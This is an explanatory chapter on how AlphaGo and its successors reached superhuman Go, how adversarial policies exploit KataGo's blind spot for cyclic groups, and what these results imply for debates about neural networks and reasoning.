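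## How AlphaGo and its successors reached superhuman play

Go programs can play people directly, so comparing the two doesn't require an estimate of the human error rate. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one. Convolutional networks suggested moves and judged positions, and a hand-written search procedure used them to look ahead. DeepMind also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, which showed roughly how much each part contributed.

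### Why exhaustive search fails

In principle, a computer can play Go perfectly without learning. The game has no luck or hidden information, so a program could follow every line of play to the end and work backwards. If one of Black's moves gives White a winning reply and another leaves White with only losing replies, Black should choose the second. Repeating this reasoning for both players at every position, from the end of the game back to the present, gives the best move. Computers have solved noughts and crosses and checkers exactly (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

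Go has far too many lines of play for a computer to search them all. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible lines of play. The same calculation for chess, with 35 moves and 80 turns, gives about 10¹²³. A computer that had examined 10¹⁸ positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

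A program can reduce its search by stopping after a few moves and estimating who is ahead, or by ignoring most of the legal moves. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made this estimate with a handwritten formula that gave points for things like material and the safety of the king. Nobody managed to write a good one for Go, because the stones are all identical and whether a group survives can depend on stones on the other side of the board.

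Go programs improved sharply after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. The program judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from there to the end, called rollouts, and averaging the results. It then spends more of its rollouts on the moves that have done well so far. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that this seemed strange to researchers who had been taught that a program must check every move, since a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack. The sampling programs reached the level of strong amateurs and then stalled. In 2015 experts thought a program that could beat a professional was at least ten years away.

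### The policy network

AlphaGo narrowed the choice of moves with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained it to imitate people. They used about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an internet server, adjusting the weights by gradient descent to raise the probability of the move the human had played. The task closely resembles ImageNet classification, except that the input is a board instead of a photograph and the network chooses among 361 points instead of 1,000 categories.

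AlphaGo's policy network has 13 convolutional layers, nearly all with 192 filters of size 3 × 3. It has no pooling, so every layer keeps the full 19 × 19 grid, which suits a network that must choose an exact point on the board. Based on its filter sizes, it has about 3.9 million weights, roughly a sixteenth of AlexNet's total.

AlphaGo's policy network took 48 grids of numbers as input. Besides the positions of the stones, these included how recently each stone had been played, how many empty points adjoined each group, and whether a capturing sequence called a ladder would succeed. With only the stones as input, a network of this size predicted 47.6% of human moves in games it had not trained on. Adding the recent history raised this to 54.7%, and adding the remaining 36 grids raised it to 55.4%. The history probably helped so much because players often respond near the opponent's last move.

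The most accurate version of AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Silver and colleagues used a smaller, faster version in matches. The more accurate version had more filters and averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, so it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. It won 69% of games against the match version when each played the move it rated most likely, but only 5% when both were used inside AlphaGo's search, because the slower network let the search examine fewer positions.

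Imitation has an obvious limit, because the move a strong amateur would play isn't always the move that wins. The second stage therefore used self-play. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting to the quirks of a single opponent. After each game the program adjusted the weights ρ for every move a that the network had made in a position s:

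Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here z is +1 if the network went on to win and −1 if it lost. The update makes each move the network played slightly more probable after a win and slightly less probable after a loss. This also lowers the probability of good moves in lost games, but over enough games good moves appear more often on the winning side, so the errors average out. This stage used 1.28 million games and took one day on 50 GPUs.

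The network trained by self-play won more than 80% of its games against the one trained to imitate human moves. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games for every move, while the network evaluated each position once, without search. Earlier convolutional networks trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. This is AlphaGo's most direct evidence of what a convolutional network could do in Go by itself, though Pachi ranked only as a good amateur.

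### The value network

The third stage produced a value network, which replaces the handwritten evaluation formula of the chess programs. It takes a position and estimates who will win as a single number between −1 and +1. Its design is nearly the same as the policy network's, with two fully connected layers at the end that reduce the whole board to that number.

Training AlphaGo's value network on human games failed at first because the network memorised the games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so 30 million positions contained only 160,000 independent results. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

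Silver and colleagues reduced this overfitting by generating 30 million new games. In each game, the imitating network played up to a randomly chosen turn, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network played both sides to the end. The training set kept only the position just after the random move, together with the final result. The errors were then 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so almost no overfitting remained. Self-play let the program generate as many correctly labelled examples as it needed, which ImageNet competitors could not do.

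The value network was almost as accurate as using the self-play network to play 100 games from a position and averaging the results. It needed 15,000 times less computation, about as expected, because 100 games of 150 moves require 15,000 network runs.

### Monte Carlo tree search with two networks

During a game AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move in the tree it stores three numbers. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and Q is the average result of those simulations for the player making the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

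Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the number of simulations through all the moves available at that point and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours and the search has so far neglected. It shrinks each time the search tries the move.

Suppose a position has three plausible moves and 100 simulations so far, so √ΣN is 10, and let c be 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
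|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.3 × 10 / 16 = 0.188 | 0.638 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.167 | 0.567 |

Move A has the best average result and the highest probability, but the next simulation goes to B because B looks nearly as good and has been tried only 15 times. The simulation continues from B, choosing each player's moves by the same rule, until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree.

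AlphaGo evaluates the position at the end of each search path in two ways and averages the results. The value network gives an estimate v, and a rollout to the end of the game gives a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If v is 0.3 and the rollout ends in a loss, the evaluation is (0.3 − 1)/2 = −0.35. For rollouts, AlphaGo uses a much simpler policy with no deep network. It predicts only 24.2% of expert moves, but it chooses a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

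The program then uses the result to update N and Q for every move on the path. If the simulation through B returned a poor result of −0.6, B's average would fall from 0.45 to 0.384 and its score to 0.562, so the next simulation would go to A. After more than 40 simulations have reached a position at the edge of the tree, the program adds it to the tree, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves from there. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, because one outlier distorts a count less than an average.

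In matches the constant c was 5, which favours exploration much more strongly. With that value, C's score in the table would rise to 1.233, well above A's 0.870, but B would still rank first with 1.388.

AlphaGo's search took its move probabilities from the network trained to imitate people, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suppose this worked better because a search needs several candidates to compare, and people consider a varied set of promising moves while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the self-play network's games.

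### Removing parts of AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo, all on the same machine with five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network used probabilities from a simple hand-designed set of local patterns.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
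| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts by 713, and removing the value network by 474. The policy network without search and the search without deep networks were about equally strong, at 1,517 and 1,457, and both were weaker than Crazy Stone, the best commercial program, at 1,929. AlphaGo, which combined search with deep networks, was more than 1,300 points stronger than the policy network or the search alone.

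The rollouts helped even though they were less accurate than the value network, probably because their errors were different. The value network estimates the result if a strong but slow player finished the game, while a rollout plays the game to the end with weak moves and scores the result exactly.

In another test, cutting AlphaGo's GPUs from eight to one lowered its rating by 709 points, about as much as removing the rollouts. A version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs reached a rating of 3,140.

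The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving that program four handicap stones, which are free moves at the start.

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

The distributed version of AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan was a 2 dan professional, seven ranks below the top. He won two of the five informal games, which were played with much less time. By prior agreement, only the formal games counted, but the overall score of 8–2 describes AlphaGo's strength at that point better than 5–0.

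Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a far harder opponent. For the match in Seoul, DeepMind enlarged both networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played using search. The program ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

The best-known move of the match was the program's 37th in the second game, a stone placed high on the right side that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." According to Dean, DeepMind's engineers found that the network trained on human moves had given it a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

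AlphaGo could play move 37 despite its low probability because its search gives each untried move a bonus that grows with the square root of the total number of simulations. With a move probability P of 0.0001 and an exploration constant c of 5, the bonus is only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations but reaches 0.5 after a million, so a low probability delays a move but doesn't exclude it. Once the search had tried move 37, it must have evaluated the resulting positions well enough to keep exploring them. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played the move, and neither would one that searched only moves people like.

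On the 78th move of the fourth game, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre, a move to which the policy network had given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when the value network still put its chance of winning at around 70%, and that the estimate fell sharply only at about move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked senseless even to amateurs, and resigned. A search guided by a policy network looks deeply only at the moves the network rates highly, so it may run too few simulations of a strong but unexpected reply before time runs out.

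In January 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, played top professionals anonymously online and won 60 games out of 60. It beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 that May. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this doesn't show that the game was close. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it gave up points for safety.

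No top professional has since come close on equal terms in ordinary play, although people have beaten Go programs in other ways. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match 2–1 against KataGo, a free program that follows the later AlphaGo design, but he started with two handicap stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### AlphaGo Zero

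DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, starting from random weights and random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They removed the hand-designed input grids, leaving only the positions of the stones over the last few turns. They also merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs and dropped the rollouts, so the network alone evaluated positions.

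The new training method used search as the teacher. At each turn in a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and turns the visit counts into probabilities, called π. In the worked example above, counts of 80, 15 and 5 give 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, whereas the network had suggested 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search has looked ahead and the network has not, so π is usually the better guide. When the game ends, its result z supplies a target for the value v. Training then minimises

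(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's. It is 0.70 for the numbers in the example and would fall to 0.61 if the network learned to give 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 directly. The last term limits overfitting by discouraging large weights θ (its c is a different constant from the one in the search).

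After training, the network could suggest in one pass moves that had previously taken 1,600 simulations to find. The next search started from these suggestions and found still better moves, which became the next training targets. Two measures kept this process from going wrong. The program added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tried moves the network had rated as unlikely. A new network also had to beat the current best one in more than 55% of 400 games before it could generate training data.

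Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that program 100–0, using 4 TPUs in the match to its opponent's 48. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program, which was nonetheless beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer some that professionals had not known. However, it learned ladders surprisingly late. A ladder is a chain of forced captures that can zigzag across the whole board. Beginners learn it in one of their first lessons because the same two-step pattern repeats until it meets the edge or another stone, and a person who has grasped the rule can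 apply it at any length. The earlier AlphaGo used hand-written code to work out ladders, and the results filled two of its 48 input grids. AlphaGo Zero had to learn ladders from examples through small filters.

Part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over earlier versions came from residual connections, which Microsoft researchers had introduced for image recognition on ImageNet less than two years earlier. Silver and colleagues tested the old and new designs on the same set of games and found that residual connections added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

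### The Zero network with and without search

The researchers also entered the network in a tournament where it played without search, choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability. The other programs had five seconds for each move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
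| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the same network with search, though the formula is not very reliable for gaps that large. Ke Jie was rated about 3,700 at the time (World Economic Forum, 2017), so the network alone was well below the best human players and the full program was well above them. Ratings for people and programs come from mostly separate pools, so these comparisons are approximate, but the gaps are too large for that to change the ranking.

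The network alone was still strong. Its Elo rating of 3,055 was close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using 176 GPUs, and about 1,500 points above that of AlphaGo's original policy network playing without search. A convolutional network can evidently play at roughly a professional level while evaluating each position only once and looking no moves ahead.

Search contributed to the network's own strength as well as to the remaining 2,130 Elo points, because the network learned its moves by imitating what search had found over millions of games. Even then, the program reached superhuman play only when it also searched during the game. This counts against taking Go as evidence that pattern recognition can replace step-by-step calculation, since the winning program relied on such calculation in both training and play.

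### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that a Go position has the same value when rotated or reflected, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017), did without both. It also allowed for draws and updated one network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had required a new network to win 55% of games against the current best before replacing it. AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except for the exploratory noise, which was scaled to the number of legal moves.

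AlphaZero is best understood as one method that produced three programs. The researchers trained a separate network for each game from random weights, and nothing learned in one game helped with another. The chess network could not take a Go position as input. It took an 8 × 8 board described by 119 grids and chose among 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network took a 19 × 19 board described by 17 grids and chose among 362.

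Chess and shogi suit convolution less well than Go does. A queen can cross the board in one move, which small filters take many layers to relate, and pawns behave differently on different rows, so the same pattern doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. The method worked anyway. These are the results of 100-game matches with one minute for each move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time to pass a leading program |
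|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | under 2 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 | 8 hours (to pass AlphaGo Lee) |

The short training times required a great deal of computation, with 5,000 TPUs generating the games. Chess players objected, fairly, that Stockfish had played without its usual library of openings and with little memory, and that a fixed minute per move kept it from saving time for difficult positions. DeepMind responded with a longer match in 2018 under more normal conditions, and AlphaZero still won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

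AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but made up for this by choosing better which positions to search. Silver and colleagues offer a reason why learned evaluation had not worked well in chess before. Traditional chess programs assume the best reply at every turn, so if the network badly misjudges one position, the error can affect the final choice of move. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel.

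Although AlphaZero was a general method, it was given the exact rules of each game. It used them to list the legal moves, work out the position each move led to, and recognise when a game had ended and who had won. Its simulated lines of play therefore always followed the rules, and the network had to learn which moves were good but not what each move did.

### Atari games and MuZero

DeepMind had meanwhile used convolutional networks in games where the program was not given the rules. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a network to play Atari video games from screen pixels, and in 2015 they reported results for 49 games. The network, called DQN, takes the last four screens as input, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers then estimate the total score that will follow each joystick action.

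The network learns without anyone labelling the right action. The training target for an action is the points it earns immediately plus 0.99 times the network's own estimate for the best action on the next screen. If an action earns 1 point and the best next estimate is 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Estimates near a reward become accurate first, and the improvement spreads backwards to earlier screens. To keep training stable, the program replays random moments from the last million frames.

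DQN did not search, so it is the closest parallel in games to the ImageNet networks. As with ImageNet, the human benchmark was one person with limited practice. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, without sound, while DQN had the equivalent of 38 days of play per game. On the scoring scale, random play was 0% and the tester's score was 100%. DQN scored at least 75%, which the researchers counted as human-level, in 29 of the 49 games. It scored 1,327% at Breakout, where the ball and bat are always in view and points come quickly. It scored 0% at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take a long series of steps to fetch a key before scoring anything. As with AlphaZero, the researchers used one design and trained its weights afresh for each game.

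MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019 and published in *Nature* in 2020, kept AlphaZero's search but ran it without the game's rules. One network converts the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second takes this list and a possible move, then predicts the list for the next moment and any points earned. A third uses a list to estimate move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search can then look many moves ahead using these lists, without simulating the actual game.

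Training compares MuZero's predicted rewards, values and moves over several steps with what actually happened. The network's internal state doesn't have to describe the board, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the outcome. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its median score over 57 Atari games was about 20 times the human benchmark.

MuZero played on a correct simulator, which supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result, so it did not learn entirely without the rules. It had to learn to predict how the game would continue during its lookahead. Like its predecessors, it needed new training for each game.

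Dean lists some of DeepMind's later uses of the method. A version of MuZero made video compression at YouTube about 4% more efficient, and another improved memory allocation on chips by about the same amount. Specialised successors searched for faster ways to multiply matrices and sort lists, and one, AlphaProof, worked on olympiad mathematics. In all of these, a computer can check or score an answer, as it can a finished game of Go, so the program can practise millions of times without a person marking the results.

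## Where superhuman Go programs still lose

Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo, with a single unexpected move. Late in 2022, researchers announced a way to beat KataGo, a much stronger program than AlphaGo, almost every time. David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It follows the AlphaZero design and uses a residual convolutional network. Professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games.

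### An opponent trained against one program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, the adversary, trained solely to beat KataGo. On the board it could only place stones or pass, like any player. In training it had two advantages that no human opponent has. KataGo was frozen, so it never learned from its losses, and the adversary could see what KataGo's network would output for any position, though it could not read the weights.

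The adversary also used a tree search. AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense if the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search took the replies from KataGo's network instead. The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own moves. At first it would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers trained it against an early version from KataGo's training, then against later versions, and then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

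The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left some hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed, it passed too, which ended the game. The computer rules that KataGo trained under count all stones left on the board as alive, so KataGo got no points for that territory and lost. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack exploited a scoring rule more than a weakness at Go. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

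They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the second adversary found something much more serious. It used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training and 600 simulations per move in play. These are its results against KataGo without the patch, which show that the patch was not causing the weakness:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
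| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any person. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but slowly, and the figures in the last two rows are rough because each comes from only 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats everyone else, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings cannot describe such a cycle. Some theorists had argued that these cycles disappear among strong players of games like Go, and an idealised form of self-play does lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's training evidently fell short of that ideal.

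Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way. Playing online without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones. A professional with that handicap would almost never lose to any opponent. Others have since used the method against several more Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

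### The cyclic group

Stones of one colour that adjoin along the lines of the board form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group with two separate enclosed empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The adversary settles a group of its own, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones from outside. In this simplified example, KataGo is X and the adversary is O:

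```
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  .  O  .  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  a  .
```

The O stones in the middle have two eyes. The 20 X stones form a ring, or cyclic group, with no eyes and only one adjacent empty point, marked *a*. If O plays there, O captures all 20 stones.

A person would notice the danger several moves earlier and either connect the ring to a safe group or capture some of the surrounding stones. KataGo usually played elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Search could correct the estimate only if it looked far enough ahead to reach the capture. Until then, nearly every line it examined ended in a position the network rated as won, so moves that saved the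 ring scored no better than moves that ignored it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They compared each layer's outputs for two positions, one with a complete ring and one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The outputs were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few feature maps differed sharply at the 26th. They then compared the original network with a later version trained on ring positions and found that the extra training had changed the same few feature maps. This locates where the network handles rings differently from other shapes, but it doesn't show what the network computes there.

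One possible mechanism is double counting. The network may determine whether a group is safe by passing information about eyes from stone to stone. In a straight chain, a stone that receives a signal of one eye from the left and another from the right belongs to a group with two eyes, which is safe. In a ring with one eye, signals from that eye would reach a stone on the far side from both directions, so the network would count two eyes and wrongly classify the group as safe. This shortcut would be right for almost every group in ordinary games. The mechanism remains a conjecture, but it would explain why the weakness is tied so closely to rings.

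### Defences by retraining

The natural remedy is to train KataGo on more rings. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

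Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, attacked later versions of KataGo. They also tried a heavier defence of their own. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, with 18% of KataGo's training games in each round played against the adversary. The table shows how often newly trained attacks beat each version:

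| Version of KataGo | Attack's wins with less search | Attack's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% (4,096 simulations) | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% (512) | 42% (65,536) |

The attacks trained for different lengths of time, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defences. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the two figures in the last row belong to different adversaries. One of these won 81% of its games at 512 simulations and used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. It had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, but it still ended up attacking rings.

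After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, but what it learned did not carry over to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice these differences and find each version about equally easy to defend against.

The "gift attack" exploits a different weakness and won 91% of games at 512 simulations against the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had been as good as captured. One of KataGo's input grids marks the moves that this rule forbids, but the network did not use this information properly several moves in advance. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched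 more.

Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation to gain each percentage point of wins against a retrained KataGo than against the original. They thought that enough training of this kind might eventually make attacks take too much computation to be practical, but the retraining in these experiments did not reach that point.

### Defences by changing the network

Convolution seemed a likely cause of the weakness. Its small filters work on neighbouring points, while whether a stone is part of a ring depends on the whole shape, and every program known to be vulnerable to the attack used a convolutional network.

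The version of KataGo that the first adversary attacked had enough range to trace a ring. It has 40 residual blocks, each with two layers of 3 × 3 filters, and information can cross a 19 × 19 board in 18 such layers. KataGo also summarises its feature maps over the whole board and uses the summaries in the calculation at each point. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the losses, and if convolution was the cause, it must have made the right calculation hard to learn.

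Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness was specific to convolutional networks by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. *Adversarial policies in Go* puts the program just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 simulations per move. The original ring attack beat the program when it searched little, and after further training the attack also won at high levels of search. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that the weakness is not specific to one kind of network.

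*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) alternates residual blocks with transformer blocks, and reports that this cut the ring adversary's success rate from about 70% to 24%. It also raised accuracy at recognising ladders, which AlphaGo Zero had learned late, from about 59% to 80%. Direct connections between distant points therefore seem to help. But the adversary in this test had trained against KataGo rather than the new network, and KataGo's own defences also seemed to work until somebody trained a new attack against them.

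Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that plays only against itself seldom has to defend a ring, because neither side sets out to attack one, so it can misjudge rings without losing games in training. This probably explains how the error arose, but not fully why it survived nine rounds of training in which the adversary attacked rings constantly. Something about how the networks learn from those examples must also matter. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play, but it would take more computation.

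### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a handicap match in Seoul. According to 이 (2026), in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*, a report in a Korean sports daily, Shin placed two stones before KataGo's first move and had five hours per game, followed by a single 30-second overtime period. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo could not calculate during Shin's turns.

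Two stones are a large head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报, and 观察者网 gives Shin's lead at the start of the last game as 18.5. Shin lost the first game after an unexpected early move by KataGo, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. KataGo therefore made up roughly 13 points in the second game and 7 in the third. It outplayed Shin in both games it lost, but they were too short for it to recover the whole handicap.

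Shin prepared for more than a month and aimed to protect the lead. In the second game, Shin chose a long standard opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, Shin avoided fights and built territory. This was good, cautious Go, unrelated to the ring attack. Even with the handicap, the win was an achievement, since KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals and most experts had expected Shin to lose. However, PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap, which makes the result sound like a reversal of 2016.

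Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and won, while Shin, the best player in the world, received two stones from it and won narrowly. Shin's match showed how much stronger KataGo is than the best human in ordinary play, but Pelrine's games exposed an error that this strength does not correct.

### Blind spots and understanding

Defenders of the programs can fairly reply that the ring attack hardly matters to the game. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo had been widely used for about three years with no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw. The attack does not change KataGo's average strength against ordinary opponents, and by that standard the program still plays far better than any person.

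Human players also have blind spots. Even professionals overlook simple captures, and nobody has attacked a human player the way KataGo was attacked. An attacker might well find a reliable trick against a professional if they could play millions of games, wipe the professional's memory after each one, and ask what the professional would do in any position. The researchers add that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit, so the result does not necessarily extend to other systems.

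The stronger evidence against KataGo's understanding is that the error has been hard to repair. A person who loses a ring of stones once can be told that a ring, like any other group, needs two eyes, and that rule covers rings of every size. Tseng and colleagues remark that even novices learn the defence easily. KataGo was retrained on a great many rings and still lost to new ones. Its evaluations of which groups are safe match the two-eye rule across the positions that self-play produces, but fail on shapes that the rule easily covers. Testing a network trained on syllogisms with made-up words is meant to detect the same kind of failure.

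This comparison is not quite fair, because KataGo cannot take language as input. It can learn only from positions and results, whereas the novice already knows how to count and how to apply a general statement to a new case. The ring attack is therefore good evidence about what a network learned from self-play, but weaker evidence about what a network could learn from other kinds of training.

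## The arguments over whether these successes would extend to reasoning

The ring attack on KataGo added evidence to a dispute among philosophers and psychologists, who had argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks could reason. The results in vision, speech and Go had reopened the question with much stronger networks. Enthusiasts pointed to the variety of tasks at which the same kind of learning had succeeded, while sceptics stressed how much those tasks had in common.

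### One method on many tasks

Labelling photographs, transcribing telephone calls and choosing Go moves seem to require different abilities, and for decades separate groups of specialists worked on them with separate tools. By 2017 the best system in each field was built around deep networks trained by gradient descent. Enthusiasts argued that a method not tied to any one of these tasks had no particular reason to fail at reasoning, which they saw as one more task. Their clearest example was DQN, which learned 49 Atari games using the same design and training settings for each.

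The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that the benchmark tasks in vision, speech and Go were all one kind of problem. Each involved sorting inputs into a limited set of outputs, such as object names, speech sounds or points on a Go board, and each came with a huge supply of examples that closely resembled the test cases.

The word "general" is also used for two very different claims. People can apply a general method to a new task by training a new network, while a general trained system is a single set of weights that can perform many tasks, including some it was not trained on. DQN and AlphaZero both trained a new network for each game. Marcus proposed general game playing as a test of progress, and ruled out any system that learned many games separately, because the aim was to carry knowledge from one game to the next. Even small changes within a game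 could defeat these systems. When researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in Breakout, a successor to DQN that had learned the game failed.

The results were therefore evidence that the same method could learn different tasks, but very little evidence that a single trained system could do them. The closest example of such a system was an ImageNet network whose weights also helped with other photographs. The method was also less uniform than the argument requires, since the speech systems of 2016 relied on hidden Markov models and AlphaGo relied on tree search.

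Enthusiasts could reply that training a general method on a task that required many abilities at once would produce a general system. That was a reasonable prediction, but none of the celebrated results of 2012 to 2017 came from such a task.

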